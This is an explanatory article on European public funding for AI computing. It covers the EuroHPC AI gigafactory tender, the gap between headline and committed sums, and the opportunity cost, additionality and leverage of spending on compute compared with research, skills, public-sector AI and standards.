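# Public money for AI compute in Europe and what it competes with: research, skills, public-sector AI and standards

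## Who spends public money on AI in Europe, and on what

Public money for artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe pays for computing centres, research, training, AI in public services, and the bodies that write and enforce technical rules. The European Union and national governments share the cost, and both try to attract private investment as well.

Since February 2025, attention has shifted to compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. That month Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), told an AI summit in Paris that the EU would mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, with a headline figure of €30 billion. The EU's current budget holds up to €1 billion for those sites. Arguments over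 whether Europe overspends on compute can easily go wrong because one side may have the €200 billion in mind and the other the €1 billion.

### Where the money comes from

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets. The current one ends in 2027 and the next covers 2028 to 2034. The budget has no single line for AI, so the money comes from programmes with wider purposes: Horizon Europe, the research programme, worth €93.5 billion according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception*; the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the roll-out of digital technology; and the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for networks. In its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), the law that opened the way for the new data centres, the European Commission planned to finance them by moving money out of all three. Research grants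 and chips therefore compete, at least in part, for money from the same programmes.

National governments fund schools, universities, hospitals and most other public services from their own budgets, so training and public-sector AI depend far more on them than on the EU. They also co-finance EU compute and must at least match what the EU spends on the new data centres. 18 member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Portugal's bid for a site at the port of Sines comes with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That is the national share the tender requires for the first phase of a large site.

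Finally, public bodies try to steer private capital. They can lower an investor's risk with a grant, a guarantee, a loan from the European Investment Bank (the EU's public bank) or a promise to buy part of the output. The July 2026 tender relies on a purchase promise. The public side buys a share of a facility's computing hours, and a private consortium pays to build and run the facility. EuroHPC, the body in charge of the tender, hopes this will attract more than €20 billion of private money.

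### EuroHPC, AI factories and AI gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), created in 2018, buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, including some outside the EU such as Norway and Türkiye. It also awards grants. In April 2026 it offered up to €12.5 million for a three-year project to coordinate European AI work and widen access to good data (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

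EuroHPC JU reports in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that it has already deployed twelve supercomputers. The twelve include Alice Recoque in France, which is still on order and which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) dates to 2027. JUPITER in Germany is already running and ranks among the ten most powerful systems in the world.

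An AI factory is one of these supercomputer sites with equipment for AI and a support service that offers help from staff, training, and links to large collections of data. Researchers, public authorities and firms can apply for time, with priority for start-ups and small companies. EuroHPC now oversees 19 AI factories. It has also approved 13 "antennas", national service points that have no supercomputer and connect their users to one in another country. The largest AI factories hold up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. In 2025 the European Commission proposed building something bigger, arguing that this is enough only for mid-sized AI models.

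The larger project is the AI gigafactory. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) proposed up to five sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which bidders must satisfy, now allow seven: four medium sites with at least 75,000 chips and three large ones with at least 100,000. These chips are counted in "H100-equivalents", a measure of performance based on a well-known Nvidia chip. Newer chips do the work of several H100s, so a site can have far fewer physical chips. EuroHPC estimates the investment at €4–5 billion or more per site.

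Those sizes describe the finished sites. The tender splits each project into two phases. The first-phase minimum is 25,000 H100-equivalents at a medium site and 40,000 at a large one, which makes 220,000 across four medium and three large sites. The second-phase minimums are 75,000 and 100,000, which makes 600,000. Only the first phase has EU funding today, and most of the public money for the second phase does not exist yet. EuroHPC puts JUPITER, the largest AI factory, at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, so a medium "gigafactory" that stopped after meeting its first-phase minimum would be about the same size. Consortia have to submit a binding roadmap to full size, and they may build more than the minimum at their own expense.

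### Research, skills, public services and rules

Research has more schemes than any other use. In October 2025 the European Commission published *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), built around a virtual institute called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, about 0.1% of the whole programme, according to the Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). Science|Business reported that the pilot includes a €30 million call for AI models in fields such as materials science and climate change. The Commission also wants to double Horizon Europe's annual investment in AI to more than €3 billion.

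The Commission wants to use €600 million of research money from Horizon Europe to secure computing time on gigafactories for researchers and start-ups. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* presents this contribution as settled, while Science|Business' *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending* describes it as a proposal still under discussion. Counting the money under both research and gigafactories makes the total too large.

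Money announced for AI can also fund research only loosely related to it. In January 2026 the Commission opened two sets of Horizon Europe calls, worth €221.8 million and €85.5 million according to ERA Portal Austria (2026), an information service on European research. In press material, the total was given as over €307 million for AI and related technologies. Open Future, a think tank that works on digital policy, examined the larger set in *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026) and found fifteen calls on subjects as varied as two-dimensional materials, inertial navigation sensors and virtual worlds.

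Spending on skills is harder to measure. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported €58 million for excellence and doctoral networks in its October 2025 summary of the science strategy, and a month later ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported €75 million for training AI talent. The figures may not contradict each other, since their descriptions differ, but both concern scientists. Money for retraining nurses or tax officials, or for teaching statistics in schools, comes from national budgets, where it is seldom labelled "AI".

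The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is the main EU document on the use of AI in public services. Reported totals for it vary, so the Commission's own wording is the safest guide. The Commission says it is "mobilising around EUR 1 billion from its funding programmes", and names Horizon Europe, Digital Europe, EU4Health and Creative Europe, all of which already existed. The sum covers eleven fields, including healthcare, robotics, manufacturing and defence, and the public sector is only one of them. GenAI4EU, an earlier initiative to get companies to use AI, has about €700 million. Open Future notes that the two initiatives overlap in places, so adding their totals could count some projects twice.

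Writing and enforcing rules is the smallest use. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, turn those requirements into harmonised standards, which are technical documents that firms can follow to show they meet the law. The Commission's AI Office supervises the most general AI models, and national authorities check most other products. The cost is mainly salaries and operating grants spread over many institutions, which is one reason it rarely comes up in speeches alongside the other four uses.

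### What is firm and what is not

A public sum is *announced* when a politician or an institution has named it, *budgeted* when an adopted budget has room for it, and *committed* when a signed contract or grant agreement obliges a public body to pay it. A sum can also depend on a budget that nobody has adopted yet.

| Use | Sum | Period | Who decides | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: supercomputers and AI factories | About €10 billion in overall investment | 2021–2027 | EuroHPC's governing board, with the host countries | Partly committed; EuroHPC signs machine by machine | European Commission |
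| Compute: gigafactories, first phase | Up to €1 billion from the EU, plus at least as much from states | Current multiannual budget | EuroHPC's governing board and national authorities | EU part budgeted, committed only on signature; some national parts still pending | EuroHPC JU |
| Compute: gigafactories, second phase | About €4 billion from the EU, plus at least as much from states | After 2027 | EU governments and Parliament, then EuroHPC's successor | Depends on the next multiannual budget | EuroHPC JU |
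| Research | €107 million for the RAISE pilot | Current Horizon Europe | Commission, through Horizon Europe calls | Budgeted; committed grant by grant | European Commission |
| Research | More than €3 billion a year for AI in Horizon Europe | A target | Commission, through Horizon Europe calls | Announced | ERA Portal Austria |
| Skills | €75 million for AI talent in science | Current Horizon Europe | Commission; national governments for everything else | Announced | ERA Portal Austria |
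| Public-sector AI | A part, not separately stated, of about €1 billion | Existing programmes | Commission; national governments for their own services | Announced, from existing programmes | European Commission |
| Standards and oversight | No single sum | Yearly | Commission, national governments, standards bodies | Ordinary running costs | – |

On the official timetable, most of the firm €1 billion would leave the budget between 2028 and 2033. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and no gigafactory contract will exist before then. A winning consortium then has up to 18 months to get its first chips running. Payments start only once the chips are running and continue for five years.

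The national half is less settled. In October, the deadline for bids moved from 12 November to 3 December 2026, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in. That alone proves little, because bidders in large tenders often file in the last days. But EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) records that on 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Some of the national money that headlines had counted since July therefore still lacked domestic approval.

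### From headline to budget line

InvestAI, the initiative behind von der Leyen's €200 billion, is the clearest example of a headline figure that exceeds the public budget behind it. According to Open Future, €150 billion was a pledge from a group of private companies and investors, the European AI Champions Initiative. The remaining €50 billion was the Commission's contribution through InvestAI, but this was also money to "mobilise", a term that includes spending by others that public support encourages. Within that €50 billion, the Commission set a goal of €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, through a mix of private investment, EU and national grants, and guarantees.

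By July 2026 the gigafactory figure had grown to €30 billion for up to seven sites. It breaks down as follows:

- €20 billion from private investors, as an expectation
- €5 billion from national governments, of which €1 billion is for the first phase
- €4 billion from the EU, if the next multiannual budget provides it
- €1 billion from the EU under the current budget

The firm EU money is €1 billion, one thirtieth of the €30 billion headline and one two-hundredth of the €200 billion Paris figure. With full national matching for the first phase, public money reaches €2 billion, or about 7 per cent of the headline. On the day of the launch, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that most of the money was not guaranteed.

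A January 2026 regulation allows up to €4.12 billion to go from three EU programmes to EuroHPC. This is probably a ceiling for all of EuroHPC's work, including supercomputers and AI factories. Open Future read it as the EU's contribution to the gigafactories, but the gigafactory tender, published six months after the regulation, offers only up to €1 billion in the same budget period.

The headline is not dishonest, because private money that follows a public promise is real if it arrives. But in 2025, when the European Commission informally asked who might want to build a gigafactory, it received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to its *AI Gigafactories* page, and none of those proposals was binding.

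Just before the Paris summit that same month, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of which was never going to pass through the state budget. The largest parts came from abroad. The United Arab Emirates spoke of €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus, and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, of €20 billion. The total is what investors said they intended to spend over several years. Working out what the French state gave up for it would mean looking at tax treatment, grid connections, land and any public co-investment. The €109 billion can't simply be added to the €200 billion, since a single data centre in France could be counted in both.

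### The scale of private spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the companies with which Europe compares itself, plan capital spending of several hundred billion dollars between them for 2026. The €30 billion headline figure for gigafactories, which includes the private share, is a small fraction of that, and the EU's firm commitment of €1 billion is well under one per cent.

The comparison is rough because the American figures are worldwide, include buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI, and cover some spending on data centres in Europe. The gigafactory sums are also spread over several years, which makes the yearly gap wider. No plausible correction would close the gap, so a European programme to match the American companies euro for euro would need a far larger public budget.

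The same sums look large compared with other public spending on AI. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase of the gigafactories, which is more than nine times the funding for the RAISE pilot and equal to the total the Commission is mobilising under the Apply AI Strategy for healthcare, industry, defence and public administration.

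## Opportunity cost: what a euro spent on compute gives up

The EU's share in the first phase of the gigafactories costs up to €1 billion. Its opportunity cost, which no budget shows, is the value of the best alternative use of the same money. If the best alternative was a set of research grants worth €1.4 billion to European society, the compute would have to be worth more than €1.4 billion to be the better choice. If the best alternative was worth only €600 million, compute worth €700 million would still be the better choice, as long as the EU could not hand the money back.

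Opportunity cost is often confused with sunk cost, which is money that a government has already spent and cannot recover. What EuroHPC paid for JUPITER is sunk, so it is no argument for or against buying another machine. JUPITER's capabilities still matter, because they affect how useful another machine would be. EuroHPC has signed no contract for the gigafactories, so none of their cost is sunk yet.

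Crowding out happens when public money replaces private money that investors would have spent anyway. In its 2021 regulation on EuroHPC, the European Union lists it among the market distortions its programmes should avoid. A subsidy that crowds out no private investment can still have a high opportunity cost if the same money would have done more in a laboratory or a school.

### Spend until the last euro does equally well everywhere

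Economists have a simple rule for dividing a fixed budget. Let MB stand for marginal benefit, the value to society of the last euro spent on a use. The budget does the most good when

MB(compute) = MB(research) = MB(skills) = MB(public services) = MB(standards)

If the last euro spent on research produces €1.80 of benefit and the last euro spent on compute produces €1.50, moving one euro from compute to research adds 30 cents of benefit. The gain shrinks as more money moves, because the best projects usually get funded first, and it disappears when the two returns are equal.

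Here is an invented example with €1 billion to divide between two uses, in steps of €250 million.

| Step | Extra benefit from compute (€ million) | Extra benefit from research (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| First €250 million | 900 | 600 |
| Second €250 million | 500 | 450 |
| Third €250 million | 300 | 350 |
| Fourth €250 million | 150 | 250 |

In this example, spending all the money on compute gives €1,850 million of benefit and spending it all on research gives €1,650 million, but two steps of each give €2,450 million. Much of the public argument is about which use is more important. A government that spent everything on compute because it ranked first would forgo €600 million of benefit.

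The rule needs care with large projects, because a government cannot buy a tenth of a gigafactory. It has to compare whole packages, such as six sites and a larger grants programme against seven sites. A use should get nothing if its first euro would do less good than the last euro spent elsewhere.

### The cost of raising the euro in the first place

A euro of tax revenue costs society more than a euro. When a government raises the tax on income, some people work less, retire earlier or find ways to report less income, and the lost work is a loss on top of the money collected. The marginal cost of public funds is the full cost to society of one more euro of revenue. For a flat tax on income it is

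marginal cost of public funds = 1 / (1 − e × t / (1 − t))

where t is the tax rate and e is the percentage by which taxable income falls when the share of income that people keep falls by one per cent. The fraction e × t / (1 − t) is the part of each extra euro that the treasury loses again because the tax base shrinks. With a tax rate of 40 per cent and e at 0.25, the treasury loses about 17 cents, and the marginal cost of public funds is €1.20. At a tax rate of 50 per cent it is €1.33. These inputs are illustrative, and the result is quite sensitive to e.

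If each euro raised through new taxes costs taxpayers €1.20, a project funded that way has to return at least €1.20 per euro. This matters for how much a government should spend in total, but much less for the choice between chips and grants, because both cost taxpayers the same. When the European Commission moves money from one EU programme to another, nobody pays more tax, so the opportunity cost is whatever the first programme would have achieved with the money.

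### A planner's model built for India

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the allocation rule into a small mathematical model. Both work for the consultancy Accenture in Bengaluru, though they write in a personal capacity, and they apply the model first to India and then to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A government divides a fixed budget between data, compute, AI models and "norms", by which they mean local languages, values and cultural priorities. In each area, capacity runs from 0 to 1 and grows with spending x:

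capacity = 1 − exp(−a × x)

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. The constant a measures how much capacity each unit of spending delivers, which depends on factors such as good institutions and experienced suppliers. The government's control over AI models also increases by θ × D × C, where D is data capacity, C is compute capacity and θ measures how much the two reinforce each other. If D or C is close to zero, so is this increase.

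From this they derive the benefit of one more unit of compute spending:

MB(compute) = α × a × exp(−a × x) × (w + v × θ × D)

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty compared with openness to the rest of the world, and w and v are the weights on compute and on models. The government should spend on compute until this expression equals μ, the shadow price of public funds, which is the value of one more unit of money in the budget. Suppose w and v are 0.25 and θ is 0.5, which are again invented values. Raising data capacity from 0.2 to 0.8 then increases the benefit of the next euro of compute by 27 per cent. If a is 1 per billion euros, the first billion spent on compute cuts the benefit of the next euro by 63 per cent.

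For India, Singh and Sengupta turn opportunity cost into a test. They divide a 1987 estimate of the marginal cost of public funds, 1.54 to 2.17, by an α of 0.7 to get a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. Under this test, programmes that leave chips idle or produce datasets nobody uses should not grow until they meet the threshold. Singh and Sengupta also suggest targets, such as using more than 75 per cent of available chip capacity and tying more than 40 per cent of booked hours to Indian-language data.

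The threshold of 2.2 is the weakest part of the paper. It is based on the marginal cost of public funds, which compares money with money, but the model's benefits are a score on a sovereignty index. No programme can pass or fail the test until someone decides what a point on that index is worth in rupees. The threshold also assumes that one more rupee in the budget is worth what it costs to raise. That is true only if the government has already chosen the right size of budget, which most governments would not claim.

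In Europe too, returns fall as spending rises, and compute is worth more when there is good data to use it on. The Indian numbers don't carry over, because tax systems differ and the estimate is almost forty years old. The model also leaves out most of what compute competes with in Europe, such as general research, training and public services. It assumes one planner with one budget, whereas in Europe the Commission, EuroHPC's governing board and 27 national governments each decide on part of the spending, and nobody is responsible for making the last euro spent equally useful across all of them.

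### At EU level, the money moves from other programmes

The European Commission attached a financial statement to its July 2025 proposal, and the statement is precise about where the money would come from. Total EU spending would not rise. The Commission would redeploy €891 million, for gigafactories and quantum technologies together, from these lines:

| Programme and line | € million |
|---|---|
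| Horizon Europe: digital, industry and space | 305.1 |
| Horizon Europe: climate, energy and mobility | 100.2 |
| Horizon Europe: research infrastructures | 100.0 |
| Horizon Europe: nine joint undertakings, including clean aviation, chips and hydrogen | 89.1 |
| Horizon Europe: food, bioeconomy and environment | 74.6 |
| Horizon Europe: health | 43.7 |
| Horizon Europe: civil security | 27.2 |
| Horizon Europe: culture and inclusive society | 20.1 |
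| Connecting Europe Facility: digital networks | 100.0 |
| Digital Europe: cybersecurity competence centre | 31.0 |
| Total | 891.0 |

Horizon Europe's share is €760 million, or 85 per cent. That is less than one per cent of the research programme's seven-year budget, but the cuts fall almost entirely on 2026 and 2027.

Some of this money stays in research. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note on the negotiations between governments, describes a protected €160 million for quantum research. This comes from Horizon Europe funds that were already meant for quantum research, so EuroHPC takes over the management but the purpose stays the same. The remaining €600 million of the €760 million is very probably the money that the Commission wants to spend on gigafactory time for researchers and start-ups, because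 the amounts match exactly.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the ceiling on the EU's contribution to EuroHPC from €3,081 million to €4,122 million. The €1,041 million increase is €150 million more than the Commission had itemised in its proposal, with €130 million of the difference coming from Digital Europe and €20 million from the Connecting Europe Facility. Without the protected quantum money, the increase is €881 million, a little short of the €1 billion in the gigafactory tender. EuroHPC would have to take the rest from its older allocation or from extra contributions, which the regulation also permits.

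The Commission published no impact assessment, so there is no official estimate of what the other programmes would have done with the money. A small cut to a programme may do little harm. If reviewers rank proposals well, a slightly smaller call drops only the weakest projects that would have won funding, and those are worth less than the average grant. Spreading the cut over sixteen Horizon Europe lines limits the harm in the same way. This argument is reasonable for culture and rail, which lose €20 million and €4 million, but less convincing for the digital, industry and space line, which loses €305 million, even if part of that is the quantum money.

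The opportunity cost also comes before most of the spending. A research call shrinks in the year the Commission commits the money elsewhere, but according to the statement, EuroHPC would pay out €681 million of the €891 million only after 2027. EuroHPC has had such delays before. In 2024, when a change in the law added the AI factories, it had to rearrange its work programme and postponed some planned activities to 2025–2027. The share of its operational budget that it committed fell from 83 to 72 per cent, which the European Commission attributes mainly to the change in the law.

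### In national budgets, the host government has to choose

According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, the EU will pay up to €500 million for each of four medium sites and up to €1 billion for each of three large ones, over both phases. A government that hosts a large site at full EU support must contribute a matching €1 billion, most of it after 2027.

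A government can fund compute by cutting other spending, raising taxes or borrowing. If it cuts, the opportunity cost is whatever it cuts, which could be universities or hospitals as easily as another digital project. If it raises €200 million in new taxes at a marginal cost of public funds of €1.20 per euro raised, the cost to society is €240 million. If it borrows, it postpones the choice between cuts and taxes and pays interest in the meantime, which on €200 million at three per cent is €6 million a year.

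Matching also makes a site look less expensive to the host government than it is to the EU as a whole. Suppose a site costs €400 million of public money, split equally between the EU and the host country, and brings the host country €300 million of benefit. This is a good deal for the host government, which spends only €200 million. The EU as a whole loses €100 million, unless users in other countries gain at least that much from the computing time. The matching rule stops governments from asking for sites that cost them nothing, but it doesn't make them count the EU's half.

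Until 31 August 2026, governments could spend what remained of their allocation from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, on compute by transferring it irrevocably to EuroHPC. A government that was about to lose the money gave up very little by doing this, but the EU as a whole did give something up, since it borrows to pay for the facility. If a government's site lost the competition, the government could use the money only for that site or for another investment in AI or quantum technology. Governments that made no such transfer now have to use their ordinary budgets or EU regional funds.

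### Grid connections, electricity and engineers

Government budgets don't show the physical resources that a data centre uses and others then can't. The clearest example is its connection to the electricity grid. An opinion article on AI infrastructure in the policy magazine Social Europe cites the International Energy Agency as finding that waits for a connection in parts of Europe can last years. Data centres could account for about 10 per cent of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030, and they compete for grid capacity with housing, heat pumps, car chargers and factories switching from gas to electricity.

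The article's main example is a private project near Rostock in northern Germany, where the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to invest up to €5.6 billion. The first 240 megawatts would match the average consumption of about 600,000 households. The site would have around 120 permanent jobs, or roughly €47 million of investment per job. A factory with the same grid connection would probably employ many more people, though jobs are a poor measure of value if the computing makes workers elsewhere more productive.

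Grid connection fees, unlike the prices of most goods, often don't reflect even roughly what other buyers would have paid, because regulated operators often allocate capacity by queue. If a data centre takes the last available connection in a region and a steel plant has to wait four years to electrify, the delay is an opportunity cost of the data centre that appears in nobody's accounts. Governments can reduce the problem by making developers pay for grid expansion, as a Social Europe article recommends, or by building where there is spare capacity. Private developers are already moving farther from cities. Sites planned for 2026–28 are on average 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for those delivered between 2022 and 2025, according to Reuters data in the same article.

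Electricity itself is closer to an ordinary good, and its price mostly reflects its opportunity cost. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a Commission report which found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. For a 240-megawatt site at full load, every €10 added to the price of a megawatt-hour adds about €21 million a year. The consortium pays a gigafactory's running costs, so the public sector pays for electricity only indirectly, through the price of each hour of computing it buys.

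Compute projects can also take scarce staff from other work. An engineer who can keep tens of thousands of chips running may leave a university computing centre to do it, and if there are few such engineers, extra money mostly raises their pay. The European Commission planned to expand its own EuroHPC team from 6 to 12 full-time posts with people it already employed, and to give EuroHPC itself no additional staff for the new tasks. The opportunity cost includes the work the six added staff would otherwise have done.

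### What €1 billion would buy elsewhere

The table converts the firm EU money into other units. According to the financial statement, temporary staff, the more senior group, cost an average of €152,000 a year, and contract staff cost €82,000. The table uses these EU staff costs as stand-ins for the cost of people in other jobs. Its second column lists the other assumptions.

| Use | Assumption | What €1 billion buys |
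|---|---|---|
| Doctoral places | €82,000 a year for four years, including supervision and equipment | About 3,000 places |
| Research grants | One senior and three junior researchers for five years, about €2 million per team | About 500 teams |
| Training in AI for public employees | One week each: about €1,900 of working time and €200 for the trainer | About 480,000 places |
| Standards and oversight staff | €152,000 a year for ten years | About 660 experts |
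| Compute | 17 per cent of the first-phase minimum at all seven sites, for five years | About 37,000 H100-equivalents |

The last row assumes that the EU pays for the legal maximum of 17 per cent of the computing infrastructure at every site and gets computing time in proportion. If the consortia build only the minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents, the EU's share would be 37,400, about one and a half times JUPITER's capacity.

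How much €1 billion buys depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a doctoral place costs €60,000 a year, €1 billion funds about 4,200 four-year places. Most of the cost of training is participants' time, so an evening course looks almost free in a public budget even though participants give up their own time to attend.

The list shows what the same money could buy, but it can't rank the uses because it doesn't measure what a doctoral place or a chip is worth to Europe. It also assumes that every unit costs the same. Europe could probably hire 50 more experts for standards and oversight quite soon, but hiring 660 would mean taking many of them from the companies and laboratories whose systems the standards cover, and the last hires would be worth far less than the first. The uses also depend on each other, since many of the 3,000 doctoral researchers would need computing time, and the chips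 are of little use without people who know what to run on them.

The Commission also could not have chosen freely among the options in the table, because EU law ties each programme to its own purposes, and schools and most training are a national responsibility. For the larger part of the €1 billion, the realistic alternative was to leave the money in the Horizon Europe lines for digital technology, climate, health and other fields. A fair comparison would therefore start with the reviewers' assessments of the projects just below the funding line in those calls in 2026 and 2027.

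## Whether public money adds compute that would not be built anyway

The EU gives up research projects in 2026 and 2027 to help pay for gigafactories. In return, it gains only the compute that companies would not have built without public money, which may be much less than the total compute in the finished sites. If a consortium would have built the same data centre anyway, Europe gave up the research for almost no extra capacity.

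### How the purchase works

Regulation 2026/150, which the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, lets EuroHPC support a gigafactory in one of two ways. It can pay part of the cost of the machines as a capital grant, in which case it owns that part for at least five years, or it can commit in advance to buying a share of the facility's computing hours. Either way, the EU may contribute at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, not counting the matching national share. This infrastructure includes chips, storage, networks, racks, cooling and basic software, but not the building or the site.

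The tender of 30 July 2026 uses the purchase. In its specifications, EuroHPC JU describes this sequence:

1. A consortium submits a plan for both phases and an hourly price for each type of chip.
2. EuroHPC ranks the bids and signs a framework contract with each winner, together with a first contract for phase one.
3. The consortium raises the money, builds the site and gets the first chips running.
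4. After a technical audit, the five years of public payments begin.
5. If the next multiannual budget provides the money, the public buyers sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand to full size.

At a medium site, half of the public compute hours initially go to managed platforms on which developers train and adapt models, and half to ready-made AI services for public offices and small firms. At a large site, the split is 60 to 40. Public bodies, companies working on EU-funded research and small firms developing new products can use the EU's hours free of charge.

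A purchase commitment protects taxpayers better than a grant if a project fails, because public buyers owe nothing until the chips are running. The consortium carries the construction risk and borrows at commercial rates, and it will try to recover both through the hourly price. A purchase commitment also makes part of the consortium's income certain, which helps more than a grant to make the machines cheaper if investors worry mainly about finding customers.

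| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| Spending on computing infrastructure at which 17 per cent reaches that sum | €0.59 billion | €1.18 billion |
| EU money per site, phase two, if the next budget provides it | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Spending on computing infrastructure at which 17 per cent reaches that sum | €2.35 billion | €4.71 billion |
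| Minimum power for computing equipment at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Current deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

Even if the next budget provides the money for phase two, each consortium has to meet its contractual targets before it gets a share.

### What a €4 billion site would receive

If a large site spent €4 billion on computing infrastructure, the EU and the participating states could each pay up to 17 per cent of that, or €680 million. Together they would pay up to €1.36 billion, or €272 million a year for five years. A medium site with the same costs would get less, because its EU support is capped at €500 million.

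A bank could treat those payments as security. At 8 per cent interest, five yearly payments of €272 million would repay a loan of about €1.09 billion, a little over a quarter of the €4 billion, if the consortium spent none of the money on electricity or staff. The rest has to come from shareholders, or from lenders who believe the site will find other customers.

Much less than €1.36 billion is firmly committed. For phase one, the EU offers a large site €200 million and the states match it, for a total of €400 million, or €80 million a year. That would repay a loan of about €320 million. If the first 40,000 of 100,000 chips cost a proportional share of the total, €1.6 billion, the loan would cover one fifth of their cost.

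The fixed sum for phase one can also lower the EU's total contribution. The tender specifications suggest that the 17 per cent limit applies to each phase separately. In that case the EU would pay €200 million for phase one and €408 million (17 per cent of the remaining €2.4 billion) for phase two, a total of €608 million instead of €680 million.

The payments probably buy less than 34 per cent of the site's hours, because the price of an hour must cover the building, electricity and staff as well as the chips. If the whole site costs €6 billion to build and run over five years, €1.36 billion buys about 23 per cent of its hours at cost price.

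### Leverage and additionality

The Commission expects up to €10 billion of public money to "unlock" at least €20 billion of private investment, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The ratio of private investment to public money, called leverage, is 2 to 1 here. It doesn't show that the public money caused the private investment. If a government gave €1 to a company that was going to spend €1 million anyway, the leverage would be a million to one.

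Additionality is the part of the investment that would not have happened without the public money. It gives a more useful measure:

cost per additional euro = public money / (total investment − investment that would have happened anyway)

With €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private money, the leverage is 2 in every row of this table.

| Would have happened anyway | Additional investment | Public cost per additional euro |
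|---|---|---|
| €0 | €30 billion | €0.33 |
| €15 billion | €15 billion | €0.67 |
| €25 billion | €5 billion | €2.00 |

In the last row, governments would have done better to pay for the extra €5 billion of data centres themselves and keep the other €5 billion. The break-even point is €20 billion of investment that would have happened anyway. Above that, each additional euro of investment costs the public more than a euro.

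Nobody can observe how much compute would have been built without public money, which is why press releases quote leverage, the amount of investment that accompanies each public euro. An estimate also has to cover the whole of Europe. A gigafactory may be entirely new at its own site but take a grid connection, chips or investors from another European data centre, which then never opens. In that case, only the compute beyond what the other data centre would have provided is additional.

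The €30 billion total adds €10 billion of public money to €20 billion of private investment. Under the purchase model, however, the consortia must raise the whole investment themselves and receive the public money later as income. The total therefore makes sense only if the €20 billion is the part of the investment that public buyers will never repay. That reading fits the tender's limits. Public buyers can spend the full €10 billion only if the seven sites spend at least €29.4 billion on computing infrastructure, so private investors would have to raise nearly €30 billion over the two phases, plus the cost of the buildings.

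Some of the money counted as private may also be public. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) lists the members of Spain's consortium as the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, an AI company. The European Investment Bank may lend as well. Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality* reported in December 2025 that the bank and the Commission had signed a memorandum on financing the sites. If €2 billion of the €20 billion came from public shareholders, leverage would fall to 1.5, and the cost per additional euro in the middle row of the table would rise from 67 to 80 cents.

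Public buyers receive computing hours for their money, so the €10 billion isn't all subsidy. If researchers and small firms get €7 billion of value from the hours, the net cost is €3 billion, and the cost per additional euro falls to 60 cents even in the worst row of the table. If the hours stay unused, the net cost is the full €10 billion. A government that needs the hours and pays a fair price can defend the contract even if the compute would have been built anyway, as it can defend buying electricity or office space. But if it defends the contract that way, it can't also claim credit for €20 billion of private investment.

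A low cost per additional euro doesn't make a project worthwhile, because the private money has an opportunity cost too. Investors who put €20 billion into gigafactories can't put it into batteries, housing or software companies.

### The market-failure argument

The usual case for public money is that the market on its own would build too little. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, an EU site, describes the joint purchase as a way to "kick-start investment". Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

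1. European researchers, companies and public bodies would make good use of very large AI data centres.
2. Without support, investors will not build enough of them for these users.
3. Investors hold back because of a market failure, meaning a flaw that blocks projects whose total benefits exceed their costs.
4. A promise to buy part of the hours removes the obstacle.
5. The extra capacity reaches the users it was meant for.

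Whether Europe needs sites of this size is a separate question that depends on what limits European AI now. The other premises can be tested against what investors already do.

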